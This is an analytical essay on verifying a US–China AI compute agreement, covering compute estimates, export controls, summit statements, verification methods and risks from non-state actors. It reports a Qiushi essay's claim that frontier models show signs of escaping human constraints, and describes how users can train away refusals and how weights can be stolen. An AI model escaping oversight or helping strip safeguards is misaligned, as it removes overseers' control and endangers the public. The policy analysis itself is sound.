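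For an inspector, the width of the range matters more than the middle. The 3 million H100-equivalents between the low estimate of 1.8 million and the high one of 4.8 million could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten days. An official figure might not help. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. An agreement would therefore have to specify the precision of the operations being counted before the parties declared their compute.

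The gap is even wider between the largest single sites. Epoch AI put Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the speeds used earlier for the missing chips, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a year at Horinger and about 26 days at Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

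The gap in chip production is wider than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that estimate, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each will have about a seventh of the computing power, on average. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These comparisons use rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real difference larger.

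### Why the yardsticks disagree

Expressing gaps in compute as time makes them easier to compare with gaps in models. If the compute used in frontier training keeps doubling every six months, a country with half as much is six months behind, and one with a quarter as much is a year behind.

| What is compared | American advantage | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A leading company in each country** | 3.5 times | 11 months |
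| **All compute in each country** | 7 to 9 times | 17 to 19 months |
| **Colossus 2 and Horinger** | 14 times | 23 months |
| **Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026** | About 25 times | 28 months |

The figures of 3.5 and nine come from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and the figure of seven comes from the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang puts Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones, so Chinese companies are doing better than their hardware would suggest.

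One reason is that American computing power is spread over several competing companies, so none can use all of it for one model. Another is that Chinese developers can copy, both by reading published research and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Scarce computing power may also have made them more efficient. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that the scarcity encouraged many of the technical improvements that Chinese companies have since published.

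Some of these advantages may not last. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once (Parekh 2026, *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

### Would a smaller gap make a deal likelier?

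A country that expects to win an AI race has little reason to stop, and its rival is unlikely to want a limit that keeps it behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This suggests that a smaller gap in capabilities would help, because neither side could count on winning.

But a deal between close rivals would be more fragile. In Gan's model, a cheating follower catches up nearly three times as fast if it has as much compute as the leader, so inspectors would have to detect the cheating that much faster.

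Parrack argues that the United States has so much more compute than China that it could exercise restraint without falling behind. An American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart can do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, since research does not speed up in proportion to compute. It could therefore use a fraction of its chips to match China's pace and the rest for safety and security. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Parrack adds that a lead of a few months has little value as long as American companies cannot stop a foreign government from stealing their models.

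This is a good argument for slowing down a little without waiting for China. But it depends on China's compute staying scattered, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. The Washington think tank CSIS's study *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which forecast the position at the end of 2025, regards such pooling as China's likely strategy. It argues that China's total compute matters less than whether one Chinese company can get enough chips to match the American frontier.

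The type of limit may matter as much as the size of the gap. An equal cap on training size would favour China. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, Colossus 2 would reach the limit 11 months before Horinger, but could go no further while Horinger caught up. Freezing each country's stock of chips would favour the United States, because it would preserve a seven- to ninefold advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. But a freeze would also stop the response window in Gan's model from shrinking, so China has most reason to refuse the limit that would make an agreement most stable. Negotiators might address this by letting China's stock grow towards an agreed ratio, but American officials would then have to agree to give up part of their lead.

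### Export controls cut both ways

American export controls are holding back Chinese chip production mainly by restricting access to the most advanced lithography machines and to high-bandwidth memory. Without those machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030. Memory is now the tighter constraint. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

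Supporters of the controls conclude that they are working. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

The United States could also bargain with controls, by offering to relax them in return for inspections or threatening to tighten them. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. But China has leverage too. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States had to resume some chip sales to get China to restart shipments of materials that American industry needed.

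Export controls complicate verification by encouraging China to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot see. Hugging Face noted in October 2025 that the controls had coincided with faster Chinese chip production. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the increase, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, but Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei.

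Inspectors would lose the kind of production records that TSMC kept in a recent case involving Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic), enough for about a million H100-equivalents, for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. TSMC had recorded the dies under the wrong customer, but investigators could later use the records to work out how many there were.

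Those records allow a rough balance like the one for plutonium. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, according to estimates that Cottier and Bye cite. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so these chips contain about 2.4 million dies. That leaves at least 600,000 of TSMC's 3 million unaccounted for, and more if Chinese factories made some of the dies that Huawei used. The missing dies may have failed their tests or still have been in storage, but the gap would give an inspector a reason to ask about them.

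Such a calculation will soon be impossible. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign dies and memory in 2026, and expects about a third of this year's chips to contain foreign memory. After that, the dies and memory will increasingly come from factories in China, and no foreign supplier will have a record of them. American inspectors would need access to SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which the United States has spent years trying to hold back.

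A one-sided embargo also discourages honest declarations. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled Nvidia chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips acquired before it was signed, and that amnesty would be hard to defend in Congress.

### Tracking functions and China's own export controls

China's distrust of American chips is a problem for any scheme that relies on accurate reports from them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demand for tracking functions in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

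If the Chip Security Act passes as part of the defence bill, it would give China more reason to be suspicious. If the first system for checking chips' locations reports only to Washington, Chinese officials will find it harder to accept a later system that reports to both sides.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, as the journalist Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

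- it involves at least 10^26 FLOP of computing;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as core national data, and of high-performance agents built for defence or other sensitive state uses. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that a company has already published would also be exempt, which covers the open versions of very large models such as Kimi K3 but not Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to Chinese state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

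Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese company whose AI agent became famous in 2025. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft is meant to prevent similar losses rather than to slow AI down.

A rule that applies at 10^26 FLOP could still be useful for verification. It requires Chinese officials to find out how much compute their companies' models have used, and an international declaration would need the same information. Although the threshold is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the Chinese government has already proposed it for its own regulations.

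The controls could also hinder verification. Sending a closed Chinese model to a shared data centre abroad, as the Oxford scheme might require, could count as a restricted export. The final rules would need to exempt such transfers, and American export rules might need to as well.

### What Chinese and American voices want

China's government supports rapid AI development. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. But in November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Publication in Qiushi indicates that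 the party finds a view acceptable, but does not make that view China's negotiating position.

Some Chinese scholars also discuss how to check compliance. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's security institute, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model a company ran and what it did. Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove this to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data. But *OVIG* found that such proofs still require too much computation for large training runs.

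American researchers often assume that China will hide its AI capabilities. CSIS predicts that China will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, for instance by building large computing clusters beside aluminium smelters or hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would attract little notice. It suggests that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances one to two years late. This is an American analyst's reconstruction of Chinese thinking, and the study cites no Chinese document that confirms it. But Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion about the unreleased models inside American companies.

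The two sides would therefore want different things from inspections. American officials are mainly unsure how many chips China has and where they are (completeness). China can learn a good deal about American data centres from public permits and company accounts, so it has more reason to worry about what they are being used for (correctness). A deal that only counted chips would address the American concern but not the Chinese one.

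The American government's position has been less steady. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that in 2025 the Trump administration opposed restrictions on the leading AI companies because it wanted them to outpace China. Some officials changed their minds after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Mythos, which it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release. An executive order then set up voluntary 30-day government checks of new models before release.

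Trump's statements changed repeatedly. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same month he told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder which of these positions would last, especially since the United States left the Iran nuclear deal three years after agreeing to it.

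Outside government, American opinion ranges from winning the race to preparing a joint slowdown. Wang thinks Americans need to settle their fears about AI to pull ahead. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Sheehan has proposed more modest "parallel" actions, an approach that Brookings, another think tank, endorses. Each government would take similar precautions at home and compare notes, for example on how to test models before release. This needs no inspectors, but it gives neither side proof that the other has taken any precautions.

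The major powers agree more about the danger itself. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, found their views converging on the most catastrophic risks. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that while both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, they also value AI as a means of competing, which makes strong joint action difficult. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, answers this kind of pessimism by arguing that even without trust, a pact needs only shared warning signs, enforceable brakes, and enough confidence on each side that the other is constrained too.

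### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The governments' written statements often differed from what their officials told reporters.

| Summit | What the governments published | What the leaders and officials said |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | China listed an AI dialogue among the formal results; the United States at first issued no matching statement | Both leaders called the relationship the most important in the world |
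| **Washington, September** | A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" |
| **Shenzhen, November** | China's account repeated the phrase about human control | Trump mentioned "joint guardrails"; his treasury secretary described an agreement on military AI |

The talks were one of the summit's main results, but in May only one of the two governments had announced them, which was a poor start. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* drew attention to this mismatch. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese reading of the same meeting, was more positive and credited the summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

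By September the United States was prepared to put plans for a dialogue with China in writing. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the dialogue described in the fact sheet would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI and meet next by November. The two governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Most specialists use that term much more narrowly, which could cause trouble in a treaty.

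The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other and the victim had to decide whether a government was responsible. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, both governments had made a narrower but firmer promise, in writing, that humans, not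 AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Almost nothing in these agreements can be verified. Each side can see whether the other attends the dialogue, and can test the incident channel by using it. If one country's agents break into the other's computers, the victim may notice and ask why the incident wasn't reported. But a government that had an accident inside its own laboratories could stay silent with little risk.

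The military promise is even harder to check. An inspector who watched an officer approve a target could not tell whether the officer had considered it or simply approved every suggestion within seconds. After the inspector left, a software update could remove the need for the officer's approval. The Oxford report was pessimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after years of work. Armed forces are also unlikely to show a rival their command systems, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

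No agreement so far limits anyone's AI, so there is little yet to violate. The talks are useful mainly because officials on each side learn whom to call and have a forum where someone could propose a limit.

### A joint proposal for checking claims

On 24 November 2026, twelve American, Chinese and European scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), the most direct attempt yet to prepare for such a limit. It appeared through the Safe AI Forum, which brings Chinese and Western AI specialists together. The paper examines past cooperation between the two countries, discusses how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, and describes three complementary ways to check it: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

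Turning goals into claims is where the summit language falls short. "AI is always under human control" gives an inspector nothing to measure. "This data centre completed no undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP between January and March" is a statement that evidence can support or refute. Applied to that claim, and using the methods described earlier, the three approaches might look roughly like this:

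| Approach | How it could test the claim | Main difficulty between these two countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Auditors or embedded evaluators read the logs and question staff | Each government would fear that the auditors were spies |
| **Proof** | The operator commits to its records with hashes, and a trusted computer repeats a sample of the work | The computer and any chip certificates must not depend on Nvidia or Huawei alone |
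| **Infrastructure** | Power meters, network taps or secure chips monitor the site continuously | Each side would suspect hidden tracking or shutdown functions in the other's equipment |

These approaches can partly substitute for each other. If China refused to let American auditors read its logs, a power meter and a sealed record might provide some of the same information. Amodo, the verification company, recommends layers of checks that reveal only a narrow set of agreed facts and keep the operator's weights, training data, customer data and test questions private. It also lists supporting tools such as proof of secure erasure, in which a computer shows that it has overwritten its memory. Inspectors could use this to confirm that no secret model remained on a machine before a permitted job began.

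A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also suit existing tools. A site with 10,000 H100s, around the size that satellites can reliably find, would need five to ten months for such a run, and a site with 1,000 would need several years. A state that wanted to finish sooner without being noticed would have to spread the run over many small sites. A rule to notify the other side of such runs, like the arrangement that Daley describes, would give the new incident channel a routine use. Each government would find out whether the other reported honestly before either had to rely on it for something more important, though the rule would not slow anyone down.

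Shih and colleagues describe mechanisms of differing maturity and conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. They are scholars, and their work binds neither government. Still, specialists from both countries have now agreed in print on what there is to test, which would make it easier to plan a joint trial like the nuclear one of 1988.

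## Non-state actors: companies, criminal groups and small developers

An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two governments, but private companies build most frontier models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Companies, criminals and volunteers would not be parties to the agreement, so each government would have to impose the agreed limits on everyone in its territory. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the first article of the draft treaty prohibits members from building superintelligence and from permitting anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it.

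### Who could do what, and who could stop them

Few companies can train a frontier model. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4. These companies are the easiest private actors to police because they have known premises, many employees and large data centres. A company's home government can fine it or prosecute its managers, and any country that hosts its data centres can inspect them.

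Current laws do much less than an agreement would require, and none of those described here caps the size of a training run. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of models trained above the same threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can restrict its availability in Europe. China requires companies to register many of the generative AI services they offer to the public, but not models they use only internally.

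Smaller developers, universities and open collaborations rent or pool chips. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect combined chips on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the American and European thresholds but enough to need approval under the MIRI draft. No single government could see all of such a run. Even if the countries hosting the chips made cloud companies report large customers, a developer could move to a country that did not.

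Criminal and terrorist groups have little reason to train a large model when they can misuse a public one, download an open one or steal a closed one. The company that runs a closed model may notice misuse first, but only the police where the group operates can arrest anyone. Hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes almost everywhere, so the main problem is enforcement. Some governments tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners, and neither Russia nor China has joined the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime.

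### Aum Shinrikyo: rich, determined and mostly unsuccessful

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), it had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people at the time and injuring about 5,500. No American agency had thought the cult dangerous before the attack.

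The Japanese authorities had much more evidence. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that neighbours of the cult's Tokyo headquarters made 118 complaints about a foul smell in one day. Members were on the roof, spraying what they hoped was deadly anthrax. Officials had asked to inspect the building the day before, and the cult had refused. The police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. In June 1994 the cult killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto (an eighth victim died in 2008), and suspicion first fell on a local man. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, police came to investigate a strange smell near the cult's main compound two weeks later. Members refused to let them in, and the police did not pursue the matter.

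Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with cult members, some on death row. The cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and sprayed it near targets that included parliament and Narita airport, but apparently nobody fell ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and was unharmed. The cult's anthrax was a vaccine strain. The head of the programme had studied virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. The cult did better with chemical weapons, although a poor batch of sarin and a crude method of release limited the deaths in Tokyo.

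Training a frontier model also takes practical experience, and thousands of chips, so a group like Aum would probably fail at that too. Running a finished model is far easier. Bleek warns that much of Aum's failure came from its own bungling and that later groups may be less inept. Advice from a capable AI model is one way they might improve.

Even routine policing disrupted the cult. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. The authorities later had many warning signs, so an agency willing to insist on entering a building might have stopped the programme without better detection.

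### The Khan network: a state's technology for sale

Aum had to develop its weapons largely by itself, whereas the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan could sell designs that already worked. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes how Khan supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network he had built to buy parts for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries where the network had suppliers or shippers. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the network sought out places with weak export controls, such as Dubai, and gave false information about who would use the goods.

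Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, and the first machines arrived in 1997. Western intelligence agencies eventually recruited people inside the network. In October 2003, American and Italian officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association that the Americans and Italians had missed another container on the same ship.

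Analysts disagree about how much Khan's network achieved. Albright and Hinderstein thought it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without Khan's help. But his customers could buy machines and drawings much more easily than the skill to use them. Libya barely unpacked much of what it bought, and the IAEA concluded that Libya could not have made the components of a weapon.

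AI models would be easier to pass on. The IAEA was alarmed to find that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and so easy to copy. But anyone who copied a bomb design would still have to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, while a copy of a model's weights is the finished product and needs only enough chips to run.

Khan's case also shows how hard it can be to tell private activity from state policy. Pakistani accounts describe him as a rogue operator, but the technology came from a government programme. A government could also blame a forbidden training run on a disobedient company. This is a good reason to hold governments responsible for violations they should have noticed, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

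A ban on AI research might lead some skilled people to sell their expertise, because it would leave them without work. As a precedent for addressing this problem, MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which offered Soviet nuclear researchers a peaceful alternative to weapons work.

### Resolution 1540 and its record

Khan confessed on television in early 2004. That April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) ordered every state to police people like him. Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) explains that the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do not cover individuals and sub-state groups.

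The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments may not help such actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire or finance them. They must also track and guard the relevant materials, and control borders and exports. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, these duties bind even states that never joined the treaties on these weapons.

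The resolution called on each state to submit a first report within six months. By March 2026, nearly 22 years after the resolution was adopted, 185 of the UN's 193 members had done so, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). These reports describe a state's laws and other measures, but are not proof that it enforces them. The committee that oversees the resolution has no inspectors. In March it also had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants to give them more freedom. One Council member's opposition has kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

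It is hard to tell how much the resolution has prevented. TIME's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* describes a study reporting that parts of Khan's supply network stayed active after his arrest. But a state without export controls now has a legal duty to introduce them and can ask other states for help.

The Security Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, requiring every state to register large clusters, forbid unlicensed training above a threshold and make developers guard their model weights. If no permanent member vetoed it, the resolution would immediately bind countries outside an agreement, but those countries could take much longer to pass and enforce the necessary laws. States have had two decades to implement Resolution 1540, while an AI threshold can become outdated in two or three years.

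### How a fixed threshold weakens

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k in

t = ln k / ln g years

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need 10^24 FLOP in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). This rate is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues (2024), which Scher and colleagues cite. Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

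| Training efficiency | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | Time from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubles every 14 months** | 3.9 years | 11.6 years |
| **Triples every year** | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| **Doubles every 5 months** | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |

The last column matters because a cluster just too small to be registered under the MIRI draft could complete 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks, even if its chips averaged only 40 per cent of peak speed. The data behind these rates end in 2023, and AI now does part of the research that produces such improvements, so the current rate may be higher.

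The cost also falls. At the chip speed used earlier for the missing H100s and a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million and 10^24 FLOP about $1.7 million. Aum could have afforded either amount, though neither includes staff or failed attempts.

Efficiency gains are already weakening the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer could have matched R1 within the limit by about April 2026. At that rate, the limit would have to fall by two thirds every year to keep the same capability out of reach. The draft's technical body could not leave these reductions to the treaty's review conferences, which take place every three years, because the compute needed would fall 27-fold between conferences.

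Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This cost is what users pay to run a model, not the compute needed to train one, so a criminal who already has access to a model can do more with the same money each year. The cost also depends on chip prices, competition and the size of the model, so the finding does not mean that a training run of 10^25 FLOP will shrink to 10^24 in 11 months.

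### Open weights and stolen weights

A limit on training does not affect models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can train away the model's refusal to help with crimes. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or less than half an hour on a server with eight H100s. Monitoring in the MIRI draft begins at more than 2,000 times that amount. A threshold low enough to catch such training would also cover an enormous amount of ordinary computing.

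Theft has much the same effect. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and copying it over a gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online. A thief would still need at least 13 H100s to hold a one-terabyte model in memory. A cluster of 16 would be enough to run it and would stay just below the draft's registration limit. A criminal group would not need the larger cluster required to serve millions of customers.

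Criminals can also wait for open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best of these was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026.

Governments have more options before a developer releases a model's weights than afterwards. They could require the developer to test the model first, including a version with its safeguards removed. The developer could also offer the model only through its own servers at first, and publish the weights after others have had time to prepare defences. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal, although users who have the material can add it back.

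Companies can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. At one megabit a second, a terabyte takes about three months to copy, compared with about two hours at one gigabit a second, so the company has more time to detect the theft. This limit does not stop an employee who can reach the drives, so companies also need to restrict physical access.

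Once a dangerous model is in circulation, governments can only make it harder to use for harm. They can press companies to fix software flaws that a model might find, require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and have cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of compute. These measures also help against criminals who do not use AI.

Open-weight models let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without depending on a few large firms, and they let safety researchers examine the models directly. Restrictions would reduce these benefits, but a rule that applied only to models that tested above a set level of danger would preserve most of them. Such a rule would still heavily affect Chinese companies, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China might want something in return, such as access to more chips.

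### Does this make restraint futile?

Opponents of a limit can argue that if responsible companies stop, someone less careful will carry on. Scher and colleagues partly agree. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold off the next developer for only a couple of years.

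That developer would more likely be a well-funded company in a third country than a criminal group, and governments can pressure companies and the states that host them. Criminals and small developers mostly lag behind the leading companies. They gain new abilities when training becomes cheaper or when a leading company publishes its model weights or fails to protect them.

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP and that a secret group can manage only 10^24. If training efficiency triples every year, the group has to wait 6.3 years before it can train such a model itself. If a leading company builds the model first, the group could have it three months later, once someone publishes or steals the weights. Restraint by the leading companies would therefore delay the group by about six years. The delay would be longer if the agreement also slowed research into efficient training,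 much of which takes place at those companies. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the group would have to wait 17 years.

The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Even a six-year delay will protect nobody if hospitals and power companies have not repaired their software by the end of it. Limits also cannot withdraw the models that criminals can already download. The argument that limits are futile is strongest against an agreement that restricts training but ignores the release and theft of weights, because a single leak of a permitted model's weights could then undo years of delay.
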